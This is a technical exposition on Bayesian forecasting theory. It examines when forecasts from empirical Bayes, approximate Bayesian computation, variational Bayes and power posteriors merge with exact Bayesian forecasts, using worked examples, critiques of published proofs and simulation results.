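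In the limit, the oracle prior also minimizes the expected total error of the one-step forecasts. Rizzelli and colleagues treat the marginal likelihood as a wrong model of the data, because the true tosses are independent, whereas a forecaster who averages over θ treats them as dependent. They show that, in the limit, the oracle value of λ is the one whose model has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That divergence equals the expected total forecast error, which the information bounds limit. By the approximation above, the sceptic's total error over the whole record eventually settles at log(2.45/0.005), or about 6.2, above the oracle's, and the optimist's settles at about 1.8 above it.

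Despite its name, the oracle prior is best only within the family the analyst has chosen, and only in having the highest density at the truth or the lowest expected total divergence. In the simulated run, the optimist's forecast of 0.647 was closer to 0.65 than the oracle prior's 0.643, because the run contained slightly fewer heads than expected and the optimist's bias offset the shortfall.

### When the chosen prior collapses

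Suppose the analyst now allows every beta prior, not only those whose parameters add up to 9. The marginal likelihood of the data cannot exceed the maximum of the likelihood, and it approaches that maximum as the beta prior concentrates around the observed share of heads. The empirical Bayes prior therefore puts all its probability on that share. After 386 heads in 600 tosses, the analyst is certain that the bias is exactly 386/600, and one more head makes the analyst equally certain that it is 387/601.

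This posterior is at total variation distance 1 from the posterior of anyone whose prior has a density, however many tosses they share. It is still consistent, so it merges weakly with everyone's. The analyst's forecast of heads is 0.6433, which is 0.0079 from the sceptic's and 0.0036 from the optimist's, and both gaps shrink like 1/n. Someone betting on the next toss would see nothing wrong, but the analyst's 95% interval for the bias would be a single point.

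Petrone and colleagues call a case degenerate when the family contains priors with arbitrarily high density at the true value. They prove that if these priors can collapse onto the true value, then under regularity conditions the empirical Bayes posterior does not merge in total variation with the posterior from any prior in the family whose density is positive and continuous at that value. The probability that the total variation distance between the two posteriors exceeds some fixed positive amount does not vanish as n grows.

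In some families this happens only when the analyst's guess is correct. Suppose measurements are normal with known variance σ² and unknown mean θ. The analyst uses a normal prior centred on a fixed guess m and chooses only its variance. If X̄ is the average of the measurements, the variance that maximises the marginal likelihood is

max{(X̄ − m)² − σ²/n, 0}.

If the guess m is wrong, the chosen variance converges to (θ₀ − m)², the oracle value, and the posteriors merge. If the guess is right, X̄ falls within one standard error of m with probability 0.68, for every n. The chosen variance is then zero, and the analyst becomes certain that θ = m. In the remaining samples, the prior is about as narrow as the likelihood. For example, when X̄ is two standard errors from m, the analyst moves the estimate a quarter of the way back to m, whether n is 100 or a million. This problem does not arise if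 the analyst chooses the centre of the prior and keeps its variance fixed.

The forecasts in this example still merge because both converge to the truth. Rizzelli and colleagues note that this can happen in degenerate cases generally. But the gap between the forecasts no longer has to shrink like 1/n. When the analyst becomes certain of the correct m, the analyst's forecast is exactly the true distribution, so the gap is the ordinary Bayesian's estimation error, which shrinks like 1/√n.

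Degenerate cases are common in regression, where many coefficients may be zero. In a standard prior, the "g-prior", a single number g controls how far the coefficients are likely to be from zero. If all of them are in fact zero, Petrone and colleagues show that the g chosen by maximisation is zero with a probability that stays positive as the sample grows, approaching 0.56 with ten coefficients. They relate this to Scott and Berger's 2010 finding about variable selection, where the hyperparameter is the prior probability that each variable matters. Its estimate can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes the analyst certain that no variable matters or that all of them do. Petrone and colleagues advise against maximising over hyperparameters that control the spread of the prior unless one wants such strong shrinkage.

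If each coefficient has its own prior variance, the oracle variance is the square of the true coefficient, so the prior becomes degenerate for the zero coefficients and remains regular for the rest. The joint posterior then does not merge with the posterior from any non-degenerate prior. Rizzelli and colleagues leave open whether the posteriors for the nonzero coefficients merge on their own.

A shared hyperparameter can avoid the problem. The Bayesian lasso, a regression method, gives every coefficient β a prior density proportional to exp(−λ|β|/σ), where λ is the shared hyperparameter and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If at least one true coefficient is nonzero, the oracle λ is finite and equals σ times the number of coefficients, divided by the sum of their absolute values. In a simulation with 15 coefficients, 11 of them zero, the oracle value is 2.31, and the estimate is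 2.50 with 40 observations and 2.29 with 300. The general theorem doesn't cover this prior because its density has a kink at zero. Rizzelli and colleagues prove separately that, with uncorrelated predictors and a known error variance, the empirical Bayes posterior for each coefficient approaches the oracle posterior faster than 1/√n, even for coefficients that are zero.

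## Forecasts from approximate posteriors, from 2017

An empirical Bayes analyst chooses the prior after seeing the data but then applies Bayes' rule exactly. For many models, nobody can apply it exactly because nobody can calculate the probability of the observed data under each parameter value. This is true of some models of epidemics, genetics and financial markets, although simulating data from them is easy. Statisticians then use an approximate posterior, so two forecasters with the same prior, model and data can still disagree because one of them only approximates the posterior.

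### Simulate, compare and keep

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the calculation with simulation. Frazier, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, describe its simplest form:

1. Draw a parameter value θ from the prior.
2. Use the model with that θ to simulate a data set as long as the observed one.
3. Reduce both data sets to a few summary statistics, such as the mean and the variance.
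4. Keep θ if the two sets of summaries are within a chosen distance ε, called the tolerance, and otherwise discard it.

After many repetitions, the kept values are a sample from the ABC posterior. In practice, instead of fixing the tolerance, people usually fix the share of draws to keep, such as the closest 1%.

Suppose Fay has the same uniform prior as Ben for the bias of a coin, and both see the run of 600 tosses with 386 heads. Ben applies Bayes' rule. Fay draws a bias at random, simulates 600 tosses with it, and keeps it if the simulated number of heads is within 60 of 386. Under a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 600 is equally likely, so her posterior is the equally weighted average of the 121 posteriors Ben would have had after each count from 326 to 446 heads. Its standard deviation is 0.061, about three times Ben's, and the total variation distance between the two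 posteriors is about 0.58. But her forecast of heads is the average of Ben's forecasts for those 121 counts, which are symmetric around 386, so apart from simulation error it is 387/602, the same as Ben's.

If Fay accepted only simulations with exactly 386 heads, she would get Ben's posterior too, because the number of heads contains all the information the tosses give about the bias. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. Models that need ABC rarely have a short sufficient summary. Without one, reducing the tolerance brings the ABC posterior closer to the posterior given the summaries, which still differs from the posterior given all the data.

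### When ABC finds the true parameter

Frazier and colleagues prove that the ABC posterior concentrates around the true value θ₀ if the model is correct and four conditions hold:

- As the data sets grow, the summaries of data simulated with θ converge to a limit b(θ).
- The function b is continuous, and different values of θ have different limits.
- The prior gives enough probability to values near θ₀. A positive, continuous density is enough.
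- The tolerance goes to zero.

The posterior concentrates around θ₀ in probability, which means that for a large enough sample, the posterior probability outside any neighbourhood of θ₀ is very likely to be small. The theorem doesn't exclude the possibility that this probability occasionally becomes large again as more data arrive. *Asymptotics of approximate Bayesian computation when summary statistics converge at heterogeneous rates* (2023) extends the consistency result to summaries that converge at different speeds.

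These conditions allow the summaries to discard a lot of information. If Fay compared only the number of heads in the first half of the tosses, her posterior would still be consistent, but it would differ permanently from Ben's, with a different centre and about √2 times the width. Discarding half the data eventually affects the forecast more than a badly chosen prior does. For the 0.65-coin, Fay's forecast would typically differ from Ben's by about 0.48/√n, or 0.005 after 10,000 tosses, when the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts differ by only 0.0007.

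How fast the tolerance shrinks determines the shape of the posterior. If the summaries vary around their limits by about 1/√n, there are three cases:

- With a tolerance much smaller than 1/√n, the ABC posterior approaches a normal distribution, and a region with 95% posterior probability contains the truth about 95% of the time.
- With a tolerance proportional to 1/√n, the limiting shape isn't normal, and the regions have the wrong size.
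- With a larger tolerance, the posterior becomes uniform over a region as wide as the tolerance, and the 95% region contains the truth almost always.

In the last case, two posteriors can concentrate on the same point while the total variation distance between them grows. Suppose Fay again counts all the tosses, with a tolerance of n^(−1/4) for the share of heads, which is 0.1 after 10,000 tosses and 0.032 after a million. For the 0.65-coin, the distance between her posterior and Ben's is about 0.87 after 10,000 tosses and 0.95 after a million, and it approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows.

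Fay's forecasts of the next toss stay equal to Ben's only because the uniform prior is flat. If both had the sceptic's prior, Fay would keep too many low values within her tolerance, and her forecast would be too low by roughly ε²/3 times the slope of the log prior density. After a million tosses, it would still be about 0.006 below the exact forecast, more than ten times the exact forecast's typical error. Frazier and colleagues show that this bias becomes negligible relative to the ordinary estimation error only if the tolerance shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), which is much less demanding than the 1/√n needed for the correct width.

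### The merging theorem

Frazier, Maneesoonthorn and colleagues (2017), in *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting*, asked how much an inaccurate posterior harms the forecast. The exact one-step forecast Pₙ averages p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ, θ) over the exact posterior, and Gₙ averages it over the ABC posterior. By their Theorem 1, if the model is correct and both posteriors are consistent at θ₀, the total variation distance between Pₙ and Gₙ goes to zero.

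The paper presents this as a relative of the results of Blackwell and Dubins and of Diaconis and Freedman, with two methods of computation instead of two priors. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't imply the paper's conclusion, for the same reason as with empirical Bayes, and the conclusion is also much narrower than the theorem's. For a coin, the distance between two whole-future forecasts equals the distance between the posteriors, so with the slowly shrinking tolerance, the distance between Fay's and Ben's whole-future forecasts approaches 1. Their forecasts end up as far apart as Ada's and Ben's, even though Fay and Ben have the same prior, model and data.

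Both forecasts use the complete record for everything except θ. In a time series, the forecast for a given θ usually depends on recent observations, and Gₙ conditions on them exactly. *On predictive inference for intractable models via approximate Bayesian computation* (Järvenpää and Corander, 2022) considers models for which this conditioning is impossible and one can only simulate the past and the future together. The forecaster keeps the simulated futures whose pasts resemble the real one. The summaries must then preserve the past's information about both the next observation and θ, a property called predictive sufficiency. Järvenpää and Corander expect the method with exact conditioning to be more accurate wherever it's available.

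### Does the argument work?

The main text of *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting* motivates the theorem with an inequality. For any event B concerning the next observation,

|Gₙ(B) − Pₙ(B)| ≤ ∫ p(B | x₁, …, xₙ, θ) |gₙ(θ) − pₙ(θ)| dθ,

where gₙ and pₙ are the densities of the ABC and exact posteriors. The text infers that since both posteriors concentrate on θ₀, the discrepancy between them disappears, and with it the discrepancy between the forecasts.

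The inequality is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because two densities can concentrate on the same point without getting closer to each other. After the 600 tosses, the right-hand side for heads is about 0.75 for Fay and Ben, even though their forecasts are identical. With the slowly shrinking tolerance, the right-hand side tends to 1.3, which is no restriction because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

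The proof in the appendix takes a better approach and compares each forecast with the true one, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ, θ₀). It uses the Hellinger distance, which goes to zero exactly when total variation distance does. Let V be the set of parameter values whose forecasts differ from the true forecast by more than some small ε. The error of the exact forecast is at most ε plus the posterior probability of V, and the same holds for the ABC forecast. According to the proof, the posterior probability of V goes to zero by consistency, because θ₀ isn't in V.

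This last step also needs the forecasts to vary continuously with θ. Consistency controls the posterior probability outside a neighbourhood of θ₀, but V could come arbitrarily close to θ₀ without containing it, and could move closer as the data accumulate because it depends on the past data. The appendix assumes that the likelihood is measurable, positive and finite, that there is a unique true value, and that both posteriors are consistent. It doesn't assume continuity, and the theorem is false without it.

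The coin from Diaconis and Freedman's example is a counterexample. Its parameter t lies strictly between 0 and 1, the coin is fair at t = 1/2, and for t just below or just above 1/2 the probability of heads is close to 1/4 or 3/4. Suppose the coin is fair. One forecaster with a uniform prior computes the exact posterior, and another uses ABC with zero tolerance and the number of heads in the first half of the tosses as the summary. Both posteriors concentrate around t = 1/2, so every assumption in the appendix holds. The exact forecaster gives heads a probability near 3/4 if heads lead overall and near 1/4 if tails do, while the ABC forecaster uses the lead after the first half of the tosses. When different sides lead at these two points, the forecasts are about 1/2 apart. This happens with probability about 1/4 in long records and doesn't become rarer as the record grows.

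It also isn't enough for the forecast to be continuous in θ for each separate past. Suppose the measurements follow a rising line of unknown slope θ, so that the i-th is normal with mean θi and variance 1. The ABC forecaster uses the fitted slope as the summary, with tolerance 1/√n. Both posteriors are consistent, and the forecast is continuous in θ for every n, but the next forecast multiplies any error in the slope by n + 1. After 10,000 measurements, the exact forecast has a standard deviation of about 1, while the ABC forecast is spread over about 100 units on either side of the same centre. The total variation distance between them is about 0.97, and it tends to 1 as n grows.

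The proof needs continuity that is uniform over the past. For every δ > 0, there must be a neighbourhood U of θ₀ in which every θ gives a forecast within δ of the true one, whatever the past data were. The earlier argument for independent data, where the past doesn't affect the forecast for a given θ, then also works here. The distance between Pₙ and Gₙ is at most 2δ plus the probabilities that the two posteriors assign outside U, which go to zero. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) state such a condition in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. Near the best parameter value θ*, they require the squared Hellinger distance between forecasts to be at most a constant times the squared distance between θ and θ*, with the same constant for every past.

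The condition can also fail for a few improbable pasts if we only need convergence in probability. The theorem states that merging occurs "with probability 1", but the appendix assumes consistency only in probability and proves merging only in that sense. Merging with probability one would follow if both posteriors were consistent with probability one.

### Scoring the forecasts

Total variation distance compares two forecasts, but measuring how much the approximation reduces accuracy requires a scoring rule, which scores each forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score is the log of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast assigned to the outcome. The quadratic score is twice that probability or density, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities (for a density, the integral of its square). The continuous ranked probability score also gives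 a higher score to a forecast that puts probability near the outcome. Higher scores are better under all three rules.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to gain by announcing something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect to lose by doing so. For example, someone who thinks a coin has a 0.65 probability of heads expects a log score of −0.647 from announcing 0.65 and −0.693 from announcing 0.5.

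Theorem 2 of Frazier and colleagues states that, under the same assumptions as Theorem 1 and for any strictly proper rule, the expected scores of the exact and ABC forecasts approach each other. It adds that the difference is identically zero only if the summaries are sufficient and the tolerance is zero. (For particular data it can vanish without that, as it does for Fay and Ben after 386 heads.)

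The first part is missing the same continuity condition. Merging is enough for bounded scores, but the log score has no lower limit, so it requires a further condition. A forecast that gives zero probability to an outcome whose true probability is one in a million can be within a millionth of the truth in total variation and still have an expected log score of minus infinity.

If the tolerance is small enough, the exact and approximate posteriors are both close to normal, and Frazier and colleagues argue informally that the exact forecast should then score at least as well as the approximate one on average in large samples. Summary statistics that are not sufficient give a less precise estimate of θ, so the resulting forecast tends to be further from the truth.

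### Counts and moving averages

The first experiment uses a model for counts, such as the number of patients in a ward. Each individual counted in one period remains in the next with probability ρ, and the number of newcomers has a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Frazier and colleagues simulated 100 periods with ρ = 0.4 and λ = 2. They gave ρ a uniform prior from 0 to 1 and λ a uniform prior from 0 to 10. For ABC they made 20,000 draws and kept the 1% whose mean and first three autocovariances were closest to those of the data. (An autocovariance is the covariance between observations a fixed number of periods apart.)

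The ABC posteriors look quite different from the exact ones, and the one for λ spreads over much more of the range from 0 to 10. Yet the two methods' forecasts of the next count are nearly the same. Over 100 successive forecasts, each using all the data so far, both methods have an average log score of −1.89 and an average quadratic score of 0.17. The exact forecast took almost four and a half minutes to compute, about 18 times as long as the ABC forecast.

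The structure of the model helps to explain the agreement. The long-run mean count is m = λ/(1 − ρ), which is 3.33 here, and the sample mean estimates it well. If the last count was y, the expected next count is

ρy + λ = m + ρ(y − m).

Errors in ρ and λ that leave m unchanged therefore largely cancel in the forecast. If the last count was 4, the expected next count is 3.60 under the true values and 3.47 under ρ = 0.2 and λ = 2.67.

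In the second experiment, each observation combines the current random shock with the two before it:

xₜ = eₜ + θ₁eₜ₋₁ + θ₂eₜ₋₂.

The shocks are normal with standard deviation σ, and the true values are θ₁ = 0.8, θ₂ = 0.6 and σ = 1. Frazier and colleagues simulated 500 observations and tried four sets of summaries, each with the variance and the autocovariances up to lag 1, 2, 3 or 4. They made 111,803 draws and kept about 500. Again the ABC posteriors are poor, and some differ greatly from one another, but the forecasts are close to the exact forecast. The table gives average scores over 500 further forecasts.

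| Method | Log score | Quadratic score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, lag 1 | −1.43 | 0.28 | −0.57 |
| ABC, lags 1–2 | −1.42 | 0.28 | −0.56 |
| ABC, lags 1–3 | −1.43 | 0.28 | −0.57 |
| ABC, lags 1–4 | −1.43 | 0.28 | −0.57 |
| Exact Bayes | −1.40 | 0.29 | −0.56 |

The exact forecast took just over six minutes to compute, about 115 times as long as any of the ABC forecasts.

Frazier and colleagues call the loss of accuracy "absolutely minimal", which is fair for a single forecast. Someone who knew the parameters could expect a log score of about −1.42, and someone who knew only the overall variance could expect −1.77. ABC loses less than a tenth of that difference. But log scores add up over repeated forecasts. A difference of 0.02 per forecast comes to 10 over 500 forecasts, so a bettor who staked money according to the exact forecasts, at odds set by the best ABC forecasts,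 would have multiplied the stake by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. (The scores are rounded to two decimals, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 150 to 3 million.) Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2021), in *Variational Bayes in State Space Models*, likewise report that small differences in accuracy between other approximate methods can become meaningful over a long evaluation period.

### From 500 observations to 5,000

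Frazier and colleagues tested the merging theorem by repeating the moving-average experiment with 500, 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000 observations, averaging the results over 100 simulated data sets at each length. They compared the exact and ABC forecasts using total variation distance, Hellinger distance, the average squared difference between the cumulative probabilities, and the overlap of the two densities.

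The three sets of summaries that include lag 2 bring the ABC forecast steadily closer to the exact one by all four measures. The set that stops at lag 1 does not, and it fails the conditions for consistency because two summaries can't determine three parameters. For example, θ₁ = 0.83, θ₂ = 0.80 and σ = 0.93 give almost exactly the same variance and first autocovariance as the true values, so no amount of data would let these summaries distinguish the two sets of parameters.

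The appendix checks the consistency conditions for the other sets, but its formula for the limits of the first two autocovariances omits the factor σ². Correcting the formula doesn't change the conclusion, because every pair θ₁, θ₂ that the prior allows lies in the region where the variance and the first two autocovariances determine all three parameters.

After 500 observations, even the lag-1 summaries give a forecast very close to the exact one. Frazier and colleagues conjecture that consistency may not be necessary for good forecasts in fairly small samples. Inconsistency matters in larger samples, where the other forecasts continue to improve.

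The experiment also shows that forecasts can merge in total variation when the posteriors behind them don't. The share of draws kept was 50n^(−3/2), which corresponds to a tolerance proportional to 1/√n. At that rate the ABC posterior never takes on the normal shape of the exact posterior, so the two posteriors don't merge.

Keeping a smaller share of the draws requires much more computation. To retain 500 draws, ABC needs about 3.5 million simulated series with 5,000 observations, compared with 111,803 with 500 observations, and each series is ten times as long. The speed advantage over exact Bayes falls from a factor of 115 to 21 with 2,000 observations, 9 with 4,000 and almost 5 with 5,000. If the trend continued, the exact method would be faster before 20,000 observations. So as observations are added, the theorem's guarantee improves but the practical reason for using this basic form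 of ABC weakens. More efficient ways of drawing parameter values can avoid much of the extra computation. With more than three parameters, the basic method deteriorates even sooner, because the share it can keep falls like n^(−k/2) for k parameters.

### Later tests and other approximations

Weerasinghe, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2023), in *ABC-based Forecasting in State Space Models*, ran a much longer test with a correct model of financial returns. They fitted the model to 10,000 simulated observations, with ABC keeping 250 of 5 million draws, and forecast the next 10,000. Using summaries designed for the log score, ABC averaged −0.8189, against −0.8191 for exact Bayes. This tiny lead doesn't contradict the argument that exact forecasts do better on average, because the order can differ in a single simulation. The choice of summaries made more difference. Summaries designed for accuracy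 in the lowest tenth of returns averaged −0.8244, so their total log score over the 10,000 forecasts was 53 below that of exact Bayes.

The same pattern appears when the second forecaster changes Bayes' rule. A power posterior raises the likelihood to a power τ before multiplying by the prior, so τ = 1/2 gives the data half their usual weight. For the sceptic, the posterior after k heads in n tosses becomes Beta(1 + k/2, 8 + (n − k)/2). It stays about √2 times as wide as the ordinary posterior, and the total variation distance between them approaches about 0.17. But after 386 heads in 600 tosses, the power posterior forecasts 0.628 and the ordinary posterior 0.636, and the gap shrinks like 1/n.

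McLatchie and colleagues prove that the one-step forecasts for all values of τ in a fixed positive range merge in total variation if their continuity condition holds and the posterior concentrates fast enough. The theorem doesn't require a correct model, but they warn against relying on it in small samples. In a coin experiment with 100 tosses, the choice of τ still affected accuracy for some data sets. The theorem also doesn't cover Bayesian neural networks, which never satisfy its assumptions.

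Newer methods train a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and data to produce an approximate posterior directly. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (2024) proves that this posterior concentrates under conditions on the summaries similar to those for ABC. *AIM* (2026) proves that such a network's posterior is consistent if the posterior given the summaries is consistent and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's posterior from it goes to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the network's posterior then merges in total variation with the posterior given the summaries. This is more than forecasting one step ahead requires, as Fay's example shows, but it doesn't bring the network's posterior close to the posterior given all the data.

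Wang and Nott (2026) point out in *Learning the distance for ABC and localized neural posterior estimation* that a weighted average of ABC forecasts based on different summaries is itself an ABC forecast, in which each draw first selects a set of summaries at random. So if every set gives a consistent posterior, the combination does too, and under uniform continuity its forecast merges with the exact one.

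All these guarantees concern the forecast at one large sample size. A forecaster who is scored at every step needs more than this, because an approximate posterior that eventually finds the truth may have accumulated large losses on the way. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) emphasises this point and gives a stability condition under which the effect of an approximation error shrinks as the exact posterior concentrates. The extra loss then depends on the product of the approximation error and the spread of the exact posterior. For the approximation the paper studies, the total extra loss grows no faster than log n, the same rate as exact Bayes.

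The total log-score loss can grow much faster if the tolerance is chosen carelessly. Suppose Fay uses the sceptic's prior and lets her tolerance shrink like n^(−1/8). Her forecast gap then shrinks like n^(−1/4), so her forecasts merge with the exact ones. Her expected loss at each toss is proportional to the square of the gap, so it shrinks like 1/√n and the total grows like √n.

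## Approximations with hidden states or a wrong model, from 2017

The merging theorem for approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) assumes that the model is correct and that the forecaster can compute the exact forecast for any parameter value. Hidden variables can make that forecast hard to compute, and few models are exactly correct.

### A variance that nobody observes

Financial markets have calm and turbulent periods. A stochastic volatility model represents them by giving each day its own variance, which nobody observes. In the version that Frazier and colleagues use in *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting*, the return on day t is normal with mean 0 and variance Vₜ, and

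ln Vₜ = θ₁ ln Vₜ₋₁ + ηₜ,

where the shock ηₜ is normal with mean 0 and variance θ₂. The closer θ₁ is to 1, the longer calm and turbulent periods last. Tomorrow's return depends on tomorrow's variance, and so on today's.

A forecaster can learn θ₁ and θ₂ from a long record of returns, but cannot determine today's variance. Each day's variance produces only one return, and older returns are a poor guide because the variance has since changed. If the forecaster knows that θ₁ = 0.95 and θ₂ = 0.09, the standard deviation of ln V is 0.96 without any returns. With an unlimited record of returns, the typical error in estimating today's ln V is still between 0.56 and 0.67, so the estimate of today's volatility (the square root of V) is typically off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4.

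Two forecasters can still agree, because the same θ and the same returns imply the same uncertainty about today's variance. But the ABC forecaster has to compute that uncertainty accurately for each θ, usually with a particle filter, which keeps many simulated values of today's variance. Each day the filter moves every value forward according to the model, then resamples the values in proportion to the density of the observed return under each one.

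In the experiment, Frazier and colleagues took their summaries from a simpler volatility model, GARCH, in which the previous variance and return determine today's variance exactly. The summaries were the slopes of the GARCH log-likelihood at the parameter values that best fit the observed returns. They drew 50,000 values of θ from the prior and kept the closest 1%. The resulting posteriors for θ₁ and θ₂ were clearly different from the exact ones, but the forecast of the next return, computed with a particle filter, was almost identical to the exact one. Two other sets of summaries gave nearly the same result.

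They then replaced the filter with forward simulation, which draws the variance from the model without conditioning on the individual returns. The forecast became inaccurate. More data would not help, because even someone who knew θ would, using forward simulation, make nearly the same forecast in a calm week as in a turbulent one. With the parameter values above, if today's ln V is one standard deviation below average, tomorrow's return has a standard deviation of about 0.65, but forward simulation forecasts 1.26.

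Forecast quality can still depend on the choice of summaries when the filtering is accurate. Frazier and colleagues also forecast 250 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, using a twelve-parameter model with sudden jumps, for which they couldn't compute the exact forecast. They used a particle filter with all four sets of summaries, yet the average log score ranged from −1.20 to −1.95. They had not proved consistency for any of these summaries, and the model was at best an approximation to the market.

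### Choosing the closest simple distribution

Variational Bayes replaces the posterior with the closest member q of a family of simple distributions, usually the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q, posterior). The probability of the data only adds a constant to this divergence, so a computer can minimise it without knowing that probability. The method turns a difficult sampling problem into an optimisation problem and can handle far more parameters than ABC.

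A common variational family treats the parameters as independent. If the exact posterior is normal and two parameters have a correlation of 0.9, the variational posterior has the right centre, but its standard deviations are 44% of the exact ones. This proportion stays the same as data accumulate, so the two posteriors concentrate on the same point but never merge in total variation.

With hidden states, the approximation must also include one or more unknown states for every observation. For each θ, variational Bayes replaces the log-likelihood with a lower bound. The gap between the two is the divergence of the approximate distribution of the states from the exact one, and it can grow in proportion to n, as fast as the evidence about θ. If the gap varies with θ, the method favours the values at which the states are easiest to approximate.

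In *Variational Bayes in State Space Models*, Frazier and colleagues prove that a variational point estimate is consistent if the shortfall per observation at the true value goes to zero. Otherwise, a variational posterior may concentrate on a wrong value. They give an example with a hidden state X and observations Y:

Xₜ₊₁ = ρXₜ + εₜ,  Yₜ = αXₜ + uₜ,

where the shocks are standard normal. The approximation gives every hidden state mean 0, whatever the data, and adjusts only how persistent the states are. The average of (Yₜ − αXₜ)² is then Yₜ² + α² Var(Xₜ), so any α other than 0 makes the fit worse. The variational posterior becomes certain that α = 0, meaning that the hidden state has no effect on the data. (Their lemma adds that ρ goes to its smallest allowed value, but when α is 0 the best attainable bound is the same for every ρ.)

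If the true values are α = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the exact forecast follows the recent data and has a standard deviation of about 1.54. The variational forecast approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the recent data. Practical methods use better approximations, in which each state's mean can follow the data, but they may still leave a shortfall that grows with n.

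### Ten thousand forecasts

Frazier and colleagues tested three such methods on simulated data. Each observation was the sum of a hidden mean and a normal error with a hidden variance. In one design only the mean was persistent, in another only the variance, and in the last both were. Each series had 11,000 observations, and forecasting began after the first 1,000. They compared exact Bayes with the following approximations:

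- Loaiza-Maya and colleagues' method approximates only the posterior of the fixed parameters and simulates the states from their exact distribution given those parameters.
- Quiroz and colleagues' method uses normal approximations for both the parameters and the states.
- Chan and Yu's method assumes that the log variance follows a random walk, so the comparison includes it only for the design with a persistent variance.

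The table gives average log scores over the 10,000 forecasts.

| Method | Persistent mean | Persistent variance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parameters known | −1.259 | −1.192 | −1.268 |
| Exact Bayes | −1.260 | −1.193 | −1.268 |
| Loaiza-Maya and colleagues | −1.261 | −1.194 | −1.271 |
| Chan and Yu | – | −1.205 | – |
| Quiroz and colleagues | −1.262 | −1.212 | −1.301 |

The method that simulates the states exactly lost almost nothing. Quiroz and colleagues' method lost 0.002 per forecast in the simplest design but 0.033 in the hardest, or about 330 over the whole run. Its average score for 95% prediction intervals in the hardest design was −4.71, compared with −4.42 for exact Bayes. Frazier and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the method's posteriors have tails that are too thin. When only the variance was persistent, the method's errors in estimating the hidden volatility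 were about ten times those of exact Bayes. It was also the slowest method, taking about two minutes per series compared with just over one for exact Bayes.

Frazier and colleagues conclude that inconsistency matters mainly in very large samples, but the log scores only partly support this. In the hardest design, the average loss from Quiroz and colleagues' method was 0.033 over 100 forecasts, 0.011 over 1,000 and 0.033 over 10,000, so it didn't grow steadily with sample size. A longer evaluation makes a small loss easier to distinguish from chance, even if the loss isn't growing.

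### Agreeing on the best wrong answer

A model is misspecified if no value of its parameter gives the true distribution P₀. For independent data, the posterior then usually concentrates on the best-fitting value θ*, which minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P₀, P_θ). Forecasters with different priors settle on the same θ*, so their forecasts merge with each other but not with the forecasts given by P₀.

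*Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even the best-fitting model forecasts very badly. Half the measurements come from a normal distribution centred on −1.5 and half from one centred on 1.5, both with standard deviation 0.2. The model assumes a single normal distribution with the same standard deviation and an unknown centre. The best-fitting centre is 0, the overall mean. Bayesians with different priors eventually all forecast a value near 0, where measurements almost never fall. Their forecasts are nearly identical, but the total variation distance between those forecasts and the true distribution is above 0.999.

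Variational Bayes usually leads to the same wrong answer as exact Bayes. Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, consider models with a fixed number of parameters and no hidden variables for individual observations. They assume that the prior density is positive and continuous near θ*, that the data can distinguish θ* from other values, and that the likelihood is smooth near θ*. The exact posterior then concentrates on θ*. Parameters that no longer vary are independent, so the simple family can match this limit. Wang and Blei prove that the variational posterior also concentrates on θ*.

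So the distance between the variational and exact forecasts goes to zero, but the distance between the exact forecast and the truth doesn't. Wang and Blei conclude that someone who wants good forecasts should improve the model before the approximation. This is sensible advice for very large samples, but the theorem doesn't give a sample size at which it begins to apply. If the model is only slightly wrong, the approximation may add more error to the forecasts than the model does at any realistic sample size.

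The variational posterior is also generally narrower than the exact one. Wang and Blei point out that when the model is wrong, this doesn't necessarily make its intervals less reliable, because the exact posterior's intervals may be far too narrow or far too wide.

### When approximations settle on different values

If every observation has its own hidden variable, the limit of variational Bayes depends on the lower bound instead of the likelihood. Wang and Blei define a "variational model" by treating the exponential of this bound, suitably rescaled, as a likelihood. They show that the variational posterior concentrates on this model's best-fitting value, which can differ from that of the original model. In the example with α, the original model is correct and exact Bayes converges to the true α, but the variational posterior converges to 0.

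In Wang and Blei's simulations, variational Bayes and exact sampling ended up with similar results. Wang and Blei generated word counts for documents from a model with 15 topics and fitted one with 10. From 200 documents onward, the two methods were about equally close to the limit of the exact posterior and forecast new documents about equally well. They found similar agreement when they fitted a Poisson model to counts that varied more than a Poisson model allows.

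When the model is wrong, ABC can also converge to a different value than exact Bayes, because it matches only the chosen summaries. Suppose waiting times are exponential with mean 1, but the model assumes they are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1. Exact Bayes converges to the true mean, 1, while ABC with the sample median as its summary converges to the true median, 0.69. The two forecasts stay about 0.12 apart in total variation, however many waiting times both forecasters see. If the data had been normal, the forecasts would have merged, because the mean and median would have been equal.

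### Posteriors built on a forecasting loss

If no parameter value is true, a forecaster may prefer the value that forecasts best for a particular purpose. A bank worried about large losses, for example, might care only about the lowest tenth of returns. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction*, replace the log-likelihood with Sₙ(θ), the total score of the one-step forecasts that θ would have given:

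posterior density ∝ exp(w Sₙ(θ)) × prior density.

The constant w controls how much weight the data receive. With the log score and w = 1, this is the ordinary posterior.

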